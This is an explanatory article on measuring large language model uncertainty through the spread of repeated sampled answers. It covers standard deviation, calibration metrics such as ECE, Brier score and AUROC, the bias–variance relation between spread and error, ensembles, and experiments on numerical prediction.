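# The standard deviation of repeated model answers as a measure of uncertainty, and min-max normalisation of uncertainty scores

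## What is measured when a model answers the same question several times?

A large language model builds its answer to a prompt one small piece at a time. It usually picks each piece partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers in uncertainty quantification, the field that tries to estimate how much to trust a model's output, measure this variation. They ask the model the same question K times and compute the spread of the K answers, meaning how far they differ from one another. When the answers are numbers, the standard deviation is the obvious measure of spread. Some researchers then apply min-max normalisation, which rescales a set of scores to run from 0 to 1, so that they can compare the result with other uncertainty scores.

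Part of the method's appeal is that it needs only the text of the answers. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) develops measures of this kind for models whose providers do not expose the internal probabilities. Experiments can test whether a large spread goes with a wrong answer, but what the spread measures is a matter of definition, and the field's definitions are somewhat loose.

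### How sampling makes answers differ

A model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

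Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, use a toy vocabulary of four tokens, each a possible next move for a customer-support system: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. Dividing each by their sum, 19.125, gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

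A greedy decoder takes the most probable token every time and, under fixed conditions, always returns the same answer. A sampling decoder lays the four probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number, and takes the token whose stretch of the line contains it. In this example, about 36 draws in 100 select a token other than the most probable one. Temperature changes that share by flattening the probabilities before the draw when it is high and sharpening them when it is low. The decoder then adds the chosen token to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next token, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer.

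Repeated answers vary mainly because each one is sampled at random. The network computes the same probabilities each time under controlled conditions, although Hydari and Iqbal note that on a provider's servers, the batching of requests and small numerical details can shift them slightly. K sampled answers are therefore approximately K draws from one distribution, that of the answers this model tends to produce for this prompt at these settings. Their spread estimates the width of that distribution, and no step in the procedure checks whether the answers are true.

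### The standard deviation of five ratings

Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate the truth of a statement from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), does so five times in separate conversations, and gets 70, 80, 85, 75 and 90. The mean is 400/5 = 80. The standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the i-th rating and $\bar{y}$ the mean. The deviations from the mean are −10, 0, 5, −5 and 10, and their squares sum to 250. Dividing by K − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 62.5 and a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Dividing by K = 5 instead gives 50 and 7.1.

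The divisor K − 1, known as Bessel's correction, compensates for the fact that five numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of the distribution they came from. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to ratings from 0 to 5, with ten repetitions for each of 30 questions and 100 personas, because it treats the ten ratings as a sample from a larger population. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, instead divides by K when estimating the variance of benchmark results, because the correction removes bias but makes the error larger. NumPy's standard-deviation function divides by K by default, and pandas' divides by K − 1. At K = 5, dividing by K − 1 makes the standard deviation 12% larger. The factor is the same for every question, so the choice of divisor cannot change which of two questions has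 the larger spread, but it can mislead anyone comparing figures across papers.

The mean and the standard deviation are easy to confuse because a truth rating already expresses a degree of belief. The standard deviation measures how stable the rating is, so five ratings of 50 have a standard deviation of zero, even though a rating of 50 means complete doubt.

### Uncertainty scores and confidence scores

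Predictive uncertainty is how unsure a prediction should leave us about the true answer. Lin and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the dispersion of the predicted distribution of answers to a given input. If that distribution is bell-shaped, its variance is the natural measure. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), a benchmark for models that mark student work, applies the narrower sense by defining uncertainty as the variability of the grades a model produces for one student answer over repeated runs.

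The narrow sense is convenient because anyone can compute it. But it describes the model's outputs, while the broad sense concerns how those outputs relate to the world. A model can give nearly the same answer every time and still be wrong. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, that uncertainty as dispersion has no ground truth, so researchers can only test it against something that does. In 146 of the 159 papers in the survey, they tested it against the correctness of the answer.

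An uncertainty score, such as the standard deviation of the ratings, is a number meant to rise as the answer becomes less trustworthy. A confidence score is meant to fall instead.

Uncertainty and confidence also differ in what they describe. Lin and colleagues write uncertainty as U(x), a property of the question x alone, and confidence as C(x, y), a property of the question and one answer y. In the example above, the question has a single standard deviation, 7.9, but each rating has its own confidence. Their illustrative confidence measure, minus the distance from the mean in standard deviations, is 0 for a rating of 80 and −1.3 for a rating of 90. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the question "What is the capital of France?" to explain the difference: uncertainty concerns the whole distribution over answers such as Paris, Toulouse and Lyon, while confidence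 concerns the probability of Paris.

Confidence and uncertainty scores do not always add up to 1. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, computed both from the same ten sampled answers. The confidence score was the share of the most frequent answer. The uncertainty score was the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of answer k. Entropy grows as the answers spread over more alternatives. Suppose that five of the ten answers agree on each of two questions. The other five also agree with each other on the first question, but are all different on the second. Confidence is 0.5 for both questions, while entropy is 0.69 for the first and 1.50 for the second.

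Van Buuren gave GPT-4o mini questions about a passage and then removed the passage. On the questions that depended most on it, accuracy fell to 0.05 while confidence stayed at 0.52. Entropy rose roughly in step with the loss of accuracy. This is one small model on one dataset, but it is enough to show that confidence and entropy can indicate different levels of uncertainty.

Papers use the terms "uncertainty" and "confidence" loosely. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) treats uncertainty and lack of confidence as mostly interchangeable, and *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* distinguishes them carefully but then drops the distinction for convenience. This does little harm as long as it is clear whether a higher score means a more or less reliable answer. But some papers use one name for both kinds of score, so a 0.9 in a table may mark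 either the most or the least reliable answer, which is worth checking before comparing scores.

### Calibration, ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, write perfect calibration as

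$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores don't indicate which answers are wrong.

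Five example answers are enough to work through the usual metrics. Their confidence scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The answers scored 0.9 and 0.7 are right, and the other three are wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the N answers into M bins by confidence and takes the weighted average gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

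With one bin above 0.5 and one below, the upper bin has mean confidence 0.8 and accuracy 2/3, a gap of 0.133. The lower bin has mean confidence 0.3 and accuracy 0, a gap of 0.3. ECE is 3/5 × 0.133 + 2/5 × 0.3 = 0.20. The choice of bins matters, since ten equal bins put each answer in its own bin and raise ECE to 0.36.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence score $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

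$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-o_i)^2$$

Here that is (0.01 + 0.64 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.04)/5 = 0.188. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. For confidence scores the comparison flips, and the right answer should have the higher number. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer, wager that the right one carries more confidence, and AUROC is how often you win. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the equivalent count over all pairs, with $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones:

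$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence}}{n_+ \times n_-}$$

Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The right answer ranks ahead of the wrong one in every pair except 0.7 against 0.8, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average.

Changing the confidence scores while keeping the same five answers brings out what each metric responds to (ECE uses the two bins above, and AUROC counts a tie as half a win):

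| Confidence scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| The same, each divided by ten | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Dividing every score by ten makes the scores unusable as probabilities but doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on their order. Giving every answer the overall accuracy, 0.4, as its score brings ECE to zero, but the scores then can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The Brier score penalises this because it measures both how accurate and how informative the confidence scores are.

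ECE and the Brier score need a confidence between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability, while AUROC needs only an ordering. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* because their confidence signals were often poorly scaled and they wanted to assess the quality of the ranking.

Hu and colleagues stress that an uncertainty score need not lie between 0 and 1 and is not a probability of being right. This also applies to a standard deviation, such as 7.9 points on a truth scale. AUROC can still be computed directly from standard deviations. Suppose a model's ratings of four statements have standard deviations of 39, 12, 15 and 8, and its verdict is wrong on the statements at 39 and 12. The wrong verdict has the larger standard deviation in three of the four wrong–right pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Mistakenly treating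 the standard deviation as a confidence score would give 0.25. Computing ECE or a Brier score would first require converting the standard deviations to confidences between 0 and 1, and the result would depend on the conversion.

In the survey by Liang and colleagues, 81 of the 146 papers that target correctness report only ranking metrics such as AUROC. A good result on these metrics means that the score sorts answers well. It does not mean that a score of 0.3 can be read as a 30% chance of error.

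### Spread on one question and noise in a benchmark score

Some papers also use standard deviations over repeated runs to show how precisely a benchmark measures a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a model's score is its average over all of them. *MARCA* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual web search, runs each model through the whole set several times, averages each run, and reports the standard deviation of those averages as an error bar. This error bar doesn't help identify which questions the model got wrong.

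The two quantities can differ enormously. A model that guesses at random on 100 true–false questions has the largest possible spread on every one of them, yet its score has a run-to-run standard deviation of only about 5 percentage points, because the lucky and unlucky guesses largely cancel. Wang sets out the exact relation:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance is the variance of the result on a single question when the model answers it repeatedly, averaged over questions, so the spread on individual questions contributes to benchmark noise. Data variance comes from the choice of questions. It remains even if the model never changes its answers, because another equally good set of questions would have given a different score.

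*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, has a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.08. Its "per-question" standard deviation of 0.89 is easy to misread because it describes how scores differ between questions, not how answers to one question differ. Dividing 0.89 by the square root of 37 gives a standard error of 0.15, and combining this with the run-to-run figure gives 0.17, so nearly all the imprecision comes from having so few questions.

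Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found much the same in programming. They ran 16 models on 99 problems, five times under each of two prompts, and say they are measuring the uncertainty of the score, not of individual outputs. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%, because about 80% of problems were passed on all five runs or failed on all five, at a temperature of 0.3 for most models. The pass-or-fail results for those problems therefore have no spread.

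## Why might the spread of the answers indicate how wrong the model is?

A standard deviation comes from the model's answers alone, so it can indicate error only under an assumption about how those answers relate to the truth. Weather forecasters have studied this assumption in detail for ensemble forecasting, in which they run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread of the runs to judge how far to trust the average. The same reasoning applies to a language model if the truth behaves like one more of its answers.

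### If the truth were one more sampled answer

Suppose a question has the true answer $Y$ and the model gives K sampled answers, $X_1$ to $X_K$. Assume that all K + 1 numbers are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Averaging K independent draws divides the variance by K, so the mean of the sampled answers, $\bar{X}$, has variance σ²/K. Its error is $\bar{X} - Y$. Both terms have expected value μ, so the expected error is zero and the expected squared error is just the variance of the error. For independent quantities, the variance of a difference is the sum of the variances:

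$$E[(\bar{X}-Y)^2] = \text{Var}(\bar{X}) + \text{Var}(Y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \sigma^2 = \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

σ² is unknown, but s², the squared standard deviation with divisor K − 1, equals it on average. For the five truth ratings in the earlier example, s² was 62.5, so the expected squared error is 62.5 × 1.2 = 75 and the typical (root-mean-square) error is 8.7 points. The typical error would double if the standard deviation doubled.

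Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, derive the relation this way for river-flow forecasts. Independence is a stronger assumption than the result needs, and across a set of questions it is false, because questions with large true answers tend to get large sampled answers. Fortin and colleagues proved in 2014 that exchangeability is enough, as Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, recount. Exchangeability means that the joint distribution of the truth and the answers stays the same if any of them swap places. Suppose each of the K + 1 numbers has variance v across questions, and each pair has covariance c. Then

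$$E[(\bar{X}-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\frac{v}{K}+\frac{(K-1)c}{K}}_{\text{Var}(\bar{X})} + v - 2c = (v-c)\left(1+\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The expected value of s² is v − c, so the same factor connects spread and error. Forecasters use this as a test. For example, *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, divides the corrected spread by the error and tests whether the ratio is near 1.

Even if the assumption holds perfectly, spread predicts the average size of the error and is a poor guide to the error in any single case. The Glossary of Meteorology's entry *Spread skill correlation* gives this as the reason the correlation between spread and forecast skill can be low in a perfect model. If errors follow a bell curve and K is large, about a third of them are bigger than σ and 8% are smaller than a tenth of σ. Suppose σ is 5 for half the questions and 15 for the other half. The correlation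 between σ and the absolute error is then 0.51, and no amount of variation in σ could raise it above 0.80. If σ is the same for every question, there is no correlation. In *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, Whitaker and Loughe (1998) therefore expected spread to be most useful when it is unusually large or small.

### If the truth is a fixed number

For any one question, the truth is a fixed number y, and the error of the mean splits into two parts:

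$$\bar{X}-y = (\bar{X}-\mu) + (\mu-y)$$

Squaring this produces a cross term, 2(μ − y)($\bar{X}$ − μ), whose expected value is zero because $\bar{X}$ equals μ on average. That leaves

$$E[(\bar{X}-y)^2] = (\mu-y)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

This is the bias–variance split. The bias, μ − y, is the distance between the truth and the answer the model gives on average.

Suppose a model's estimates of some quantity have mean 20 and standard deviation 2, but the true value is 40. With five samples, the expected squared error of their mean is 400 + 4/5 = 400.8, a typical error of 20.0. The exchangeability formula predicts 4 × 1.2 = 4.8, a typical error of 2.2, which is about nine times too small. Taking 100 samples would determine the model's average answer very precisely, but that average would still be about 20. The samples would look the same if the true value were 20, so they can't reveal the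 bias.

The two formulas are compatible because exchangeability is a claim about many questions at once. They agree if, among questions with the same spread σ, the squared bias averages σ², which means the model's systematic errors are about as large as its random ones.

Ranking questions by how wrong the model is likely to be only requires the bias to grow with the spread. If the bias is always three times σ, the spread ranks the questions correctly but understates the errors by a factor of 2.8 at K = 5. But if the bias is 20 on every question, the typical error is 20.0 when the standard deviation is 2 and 20.3 when it is 8, so the spread is almost useless.

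Gallant and Wilson trained ten neural networks on the same records from 269 river catchments in western Canada, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. An error shared by all ten networks doesn't change the differences between their forecasts, so the spread doesn't include it. The actual error was 2.1 times the corrected spread for the lowest tenth of predicted flows and 4.3 times for the highest tenth. When a river ran higher than anything in its training record, the error was 18 times the corrected spread.

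The spread nonetheless ranked the forecasts well by error. Discarding the 10% of forecasts with the largest spread cut the root-mean-square error of the rest by 71%, while a perfect ranking would have cut it by 86%. Ranking by predicted flow alone cut it by 65%, so using the spread was only slightly better than assuming that larger flows bring larger errors. Part of the gap between spread and error comes from measurement error and natural variability, which is why Gallant and Wilson give more weight to the gap's growth than to its size.

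Even a good match between average spread and average error would not show that spread is a reliable guide to error, because different faults can offset each other. In one simulation by Dirkson and Buehner, the forecasts were 0.3 too low on average, and their variance was 1.09 when the true variance was 1.00. The excess variance of 0.09 exactly offset the squared bias, so the average spread still matched the average error. A language model could produce a similar match by varying its answers too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones.

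### What must hold for a language model

**The samples must be independent.** This is the easiest condition to meet, because separate conversations with the same prompt are independent draws, or very nearly so. Answers repeated within one conversation are not independent, because the model can see its earlier answers. In *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B generated a long sequence of answers to a multiple-choice question, and its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Positive correlation between answers also shrinks the spread. If every pair of answers has correlation r, the expected s² is σ²(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 halves it.

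Independent draws still come from the same weights, so a wrong figure in the training text can affect every answer. That error is part of the bias, which averaging doesn't reduce.

The spread should measure differences in content, but answers such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" differ only in wording. Numerical answers mostly avoid this problem. For free text, the measure has to compare meanings. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses one minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs of answers, a measure taken from Lin and colleagues.

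Answers can differ in content without any of them being wrong. A text has many good summaries, and "How many people live in Paris?" has one answer for the city and another for the metropolitan area. A model that alternates between these two figures will have a large spread even if both are right. Spread is therefore most convincing as a sign of error when the question is clearly worded and has a single correct answer.

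This argument assumes that the model's systematic error is small or grows with the spread of its answers. The mathematics can't establish this, so the evidence has to come from experiments on language models. The assumption fails for a model that keeps repeating one wrong answer.

**Answers that reflect what the model does not know.** Training gives some reason to expect this. During pretraining, a model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and the training procedure penalises it for giving the actual token a low probability. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the average penalty as

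average loss = unpredictability of the text + distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones

The distance is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the model has too little information to tell which of four dates is the date of an obscure battle. It does best by dividing its probability among the four, so its sampled answers will vary.

However, the "true" probabilities here describe what people write. If most texts repeat a popular misconception, the ideal predictor repeats it too, with little spread. Developers' further training after pretraining and the user's choice of temperature can also change the spread without adding or removing knowledge of the battle.

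Pretrained models seem to be well calibrated as predictors of text. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 of them, the loss fell by less than 0.34%. But a predictor that doesn't use the context can also be perfectly calibrated, like the constant confidence score in the earlier example.

### Variation within one model and disagreement between models

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin. No further information would improve on a prediction of 50% heads, so the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the model gets more relevant data.

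The law of total variance makes a related division precise. The same training data could have produced many different models. Write θ for the weights of one of them, $m_\theta$ for its mean answer and $v_\theta$ for the variance of its answers. For that model, the expected squared answer is $v_\theta + m_\theta^2$. Averaging over all the plausible models and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

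$$\text{Var}(Y) = E[v_\theta] + E[m_\theta^2] - (E[m_\theta])^2 = \underbrace{E[v_\theta]}_{\text{within models}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(m_\theta)}_{\text{between models}}$$

Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* that the standard interpretation in Bayesian deep learning treats variation within models as aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement between models as epistemic uncertainty.

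Suppose three equally plausible models have mean answers of 20, 30 and 40, each with a standard deviation of 2. The variance within models is 4. The variance between them is (100 + 0 + 100)/3 = 66.7, so the total is 70.7 and the overall standard deviation is 8.4. If the truth is 40, the combined mean of 30 is off by 10, and the standard deviation of 8.4 is a reasonable indication of the size of that error. A researcher who has only the model centred on 20 would find a standard deviation of about 2, however many samples they drew.

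Adding models helps only if they make different mistakes. If all three had a mean of 20, the variance between them would be zero and the error would still be 20. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the part of the error that shows up as disagreement "visible" and the part all the models share "invisible".

### Ensembles whose members differ by design

The older methods that inspired this use of spread all deliberately vary something researchers are uncertain about, whereas repeated sampling varies only the choice of tokens.

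| Method | What differs between members | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Weather ensemble | The starting state of the atmosphere | The forecasting model, in the simplest design |
| Deep ensemble | Random starting weights and the order of the training data | The network's design and the training data |
| Dropout sampling | Which parts of the network are switched off | The underlying trained weights |
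| Repeated answers from one language model | The random choice of tokens | The whole trained network and the prompt |

Weather stations and satellites can't measure the state of the atmosphere exactly. Forecasters therefore start each run of the model from a slightly different state, with differences about as large as the likely measurement error, and the model's physics determines how quickly the runs diverge. *Ensemble prediction* (Palmer, Buizza and colleagues, 2006) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts does this. It also reports a comparison of spread with error over many forecasts, in which the two agreed well, although the spread was slightly too small for temperature.

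In one of the centre's experiments, researchers made the initial differences between runs 30% to 50% smaller. Individual runs became more accurate on average, but the ensemble became worse at forecasting probabilities because it no longer represented how unpredictable the weather was. Lowering a language model's temperature can similarly improve single answers while making their spread less informative. However, forecasters can use measurement error to decide how large the initial differences should be, whereas there is no comparable physical quantity for setting a language model's temperature.

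Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) proposed deep ensembles, which consist of several separately trained networks. Dropout sampling, from Gal and Ghahramani (2016), takes less computation. It randomly switches off some of a single network's units at each prediction, so each pass uses a somewhat different network. Foglia and colleagues regard deep ensembles as a more accurate approximation than dropout to averaging over all plausible weights.

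Training several large language models from scratch is very expensive, and the shortcuts lose much of the benefit. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small character-level models together for part of training, then separately. According to their fitted curve, separating the models halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement found between fully independent models, and separating them only for the last tenth loses about 82%. Training only small add-on modules for each model cut the disagreement by a further factor of two to four. At the extreme, repeated samples from one finished model show no disagreement between models.

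Hamidieh and colleagues avoided training new models by using ones that different companies had already trained. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models. The mixed set was better at identifying wrong answers, and disagreement between models was especially informative when the single model's answers hardly varied. On a set of short factual questions, adding disagreement with other models raised the AUROC for GPT-4o from 0.59 to 0.70. They warn that models with similar training data may make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right.

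### Can one model's samples show a lack of knowledge?

Hamidieh and colleagues classify the variation in one model's answers as aleatoric and reserve "epistemic" for disagreement between models. On this view, repeatedly sampling one model cannot measure its epistemic uncertainty.

A theorem by Foglia and colleagues complicates this. Any model treats some inputs as if they were the same. If the model is calibrated, its variance for such a group is

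model's variance = average of the true variances + variance of the true means

The last term exists only because the model fails to distinguish cases that have different answers. It is part of a single model's variance, and it is epistemic because better data or a better model could remove it. For a question of fact, such as the date of a battle, the answer is not random, so all the variance of a model calibrated on such questions would be epistemic.

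The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hamidieh and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty relative to the model's own distribution of answers, while Foglia and colleagues define it relative to the process that generates the data. If that process is people writing text, and they give different dates for the same event, then the variation counts as aleatoric even though the true date is fixed. The survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) concludes that the categories of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are too crude for language models.

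There is more agreement that separate samples cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose one coin is fair and another is a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which it has. The right forecast for the next flip of either coin is 50% heads, so even a thousand separate samples from a good model would look the same for both, with a variance of 0.25. The difference appears only when the model predicts two flips of the same coin in sequence. The fair coin's flips are independent, so their covariance is 0, while the trick coin's flips always match, so their covariance is 0.25, equal to the entire variance.

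*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) states that epistemic uncertainty can be identified from sequences in which each sampled observation is added to the prompt before the model generates the next, but not from samples of the next observation alone.

Turning this into a practical method is harder, because the proof by Foglia and colleagues requires a model trained on two independent outcomes for each input. A model trained on the same outcome twice learns to repeat itself, and its covariance then equals the total variance. Ordinary language models are not trained on such independent pairs, and they may repeat an earlier answer merely because texts are usually consistent. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024) fed a model's answers back to it. Hamidieh and colleagues note that this helped mainly on questions with several correct answers and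 had little benefit on standard ones.

Either kind of uncertainty can make an answer wrong, so the distinction matters less to someone who only wants to know whether to trust the answer. It matters when deciding what to do next, because inspecting the trick coin would settle the question, while inspecting the fair coin would not help.

### The posterior predictive view

There is a more optimistic view of single-model sampling, which is that the trained network already averages over competing hypotheses. A Bayesian forecaster gives each hypothesis θ a probability in light of the data D and weights its predictions accordingly. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

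$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Draws from this distribution vary because each hypothesis allows a range of answers and because the hypotheses disagree with each other. If a language model's outputs approximate this distribution, repeated answers from one set of weights can reflect both sources of variation. This view would also justify the assumption behind the first derivation, because a Bayesian forecaster with the right starting beliefs should expect the truth to behave like one more draw from its own predictions.

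Most of the evidence concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (2026) summarises several theoretical papers that interpret this as approximate Bayesian inference about a hidden task or concept.

Falck and colleagues tested the idea by checking for the martingale property, which every Bayesian model has. Suppose a model has seen the results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and gives the next patient a 60% chance of recovery. If it first invents results for some of the remaining patients, its forecast may rise or fall in any one run, but the average over many runs should still be 60%, because the invented results add no information.

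Falck and colleagues gave models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sequences of random binary outcomes and had them continue the sequences. After 50 observed outcomes, most models stayed close to the Bayesian reference over the next 25, but they departed from it more often over 100. With bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. In Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty also shrank more slowly with additional data than it should have. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

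Chlon, Khamis and Sheaib (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that such departures should be measured by how much they reduce predictive accuracy. For binary outcomes, they put the loss at 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. Both models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian one than to one that copies the observed frequencies. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) gives another reason not to treat every violation as decisive. Even in networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction, the standard deviation falls slightly over the first few self-generated steps before stabilising.

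Kim and colleagues saw the same early drift on ordinary multiple-choice questions, and it largely disappeared when they put five independently sampled answers in the prompt. A steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. Falck and colleagues also found more violations on longer sequences, whereas Kim and colleagues found fewer. The tasks, prompts and models all differed, so these experiments support little more than the claim that the models, all from 2024 or earlier, are approximately Bayesian in some settings.

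Even a fully Bayesian model can give biased answers. Falck and colleagues show that such a model's posterior variance equals its expected squared error when the data come from the model's own prior, but they note that real data may not come from that prior. If the model has read the same wrong figure in thousands of documents, it can reasonably put nearly all its probability near 20. Its answers will then have a standard deviation of 2 even though the true value is 40.

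## How well does spread track error in experiments?

Researchers test two properties when they compare the spread of a language model's answers with its errors. Ordering is good if questions with more spread have larger errors, and calibration is good if the size of the spread matches the size of the errors. For numerical answers, the usual check on calibration is coverage, the share of questions for which an interval contains the true value. Intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time should have a coverage of about 90%.

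Few of these experiments use the standard deviation. Most test questions are multiple-choice or have one short answer, so researchers count how often the sampled answers agree. Exceptions include the fact-checking study that applies min-max normalisation to standard deviations and an experiment on predicting numbers.

### Standard deviation and error in numerical predictions

In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to predict numbers from text. They compared the standard deviation of the sampled predictions with the error to test both ordering and calibration.

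Two of the tasks involved code. In one, the model predicted how long a program for a graphics processor takes to run, and in the other, how much memory a Python program needs at its peak. In three more tasks, the model read molecules as strings of characters and predicted their solubility in water, their hydration free energy (the energy change when a molecule moves into water) or their lipophilicity (how much more readily a molecule dissolves in oil than in water). These five tasks used Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. A sixth used artificial data and a smaller model. At test time, the model generated 32 sampled answers for each input. Their mean was the prediction, and their standard deviation was the uncertainty score.

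Park and colleagues compared three ways of training the model:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the text of the correct number.
- A squared-error reward has it sample 12 answers per input at temperature 1.0 and scores each one separately by its squared distance from the truth.
- Their own method, Distribution-Aware Reward, also samples 12 answers but scores each one by how much it improves the whole set.

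When plotted against error, standard deviation matched it most closely under Distribution-Aware Reward. Without a reported correlation coefficient, it is hard to say how strong the relation is.

Park and colleagues applied the same correction to all three models, rescaling the spread to fit observed errors, and then measured how often 90% intervals contained the truth. The average gap between actual and intended coverage was 0.03 with Distribution-Aware Reward, 0.15 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.42 with the squared-error reward. Coverage can exceed 90% by at most 0.10, so a gap of 0.42 means that the intervals contained the truth far too rarely. The 0.03 gap shows that the spread can be well calibrated after a correction, but it is weak evidence about the raw standard deviation.

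The raw figures look much worse. Each cell in this table gives the standard deviation of the sampled answers, followed by the prediction error. The error is the mean absolute error for the two code tasks and the root-mean-square error for the molecules.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | Distribution-Aware Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time (ms) | 0.014 / 0.013 | 0.001 / 0.012 | 0.005 / 0.011 |
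| Peak memory (bytes) | 2,070 / 29,500 | 0.002 / 29,800 | 303 / 29,100 |
| Solubility (log units) | 0.17 / 0.88 | 0.16 / 0.88 | 0.26 / 0.87 |
| Hydration free energy (kcal/mol) | 0.32 / 2.76 | 0.18 / 2.56 | 0.31 / 2.36 |
| Lipophilicity (log units) | 0.22 / 0.82 | 0.06 / 0.82 | 0.13 / 0.78 |

If the true value were distributed like one more sampled answer, the two numbers in each cell would be roughly equal. They are close only for running time under supervised fine-tuning, and averages can match because faults cancel out. On the molecule tasks, the error is 3 to 15 times the standard deviation. The comparison is rough because a single summary figure doesn't show variation between inputs, but the raw standard deviation is clearly far smaller than the error.

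In the table, Distribution-Aware Reward has a narrower spread than supervised fine-tuning on four of the five tasks, yet its coverage after rescaling is better. This is probably because its spread is wider on the inputs where its error is larger.

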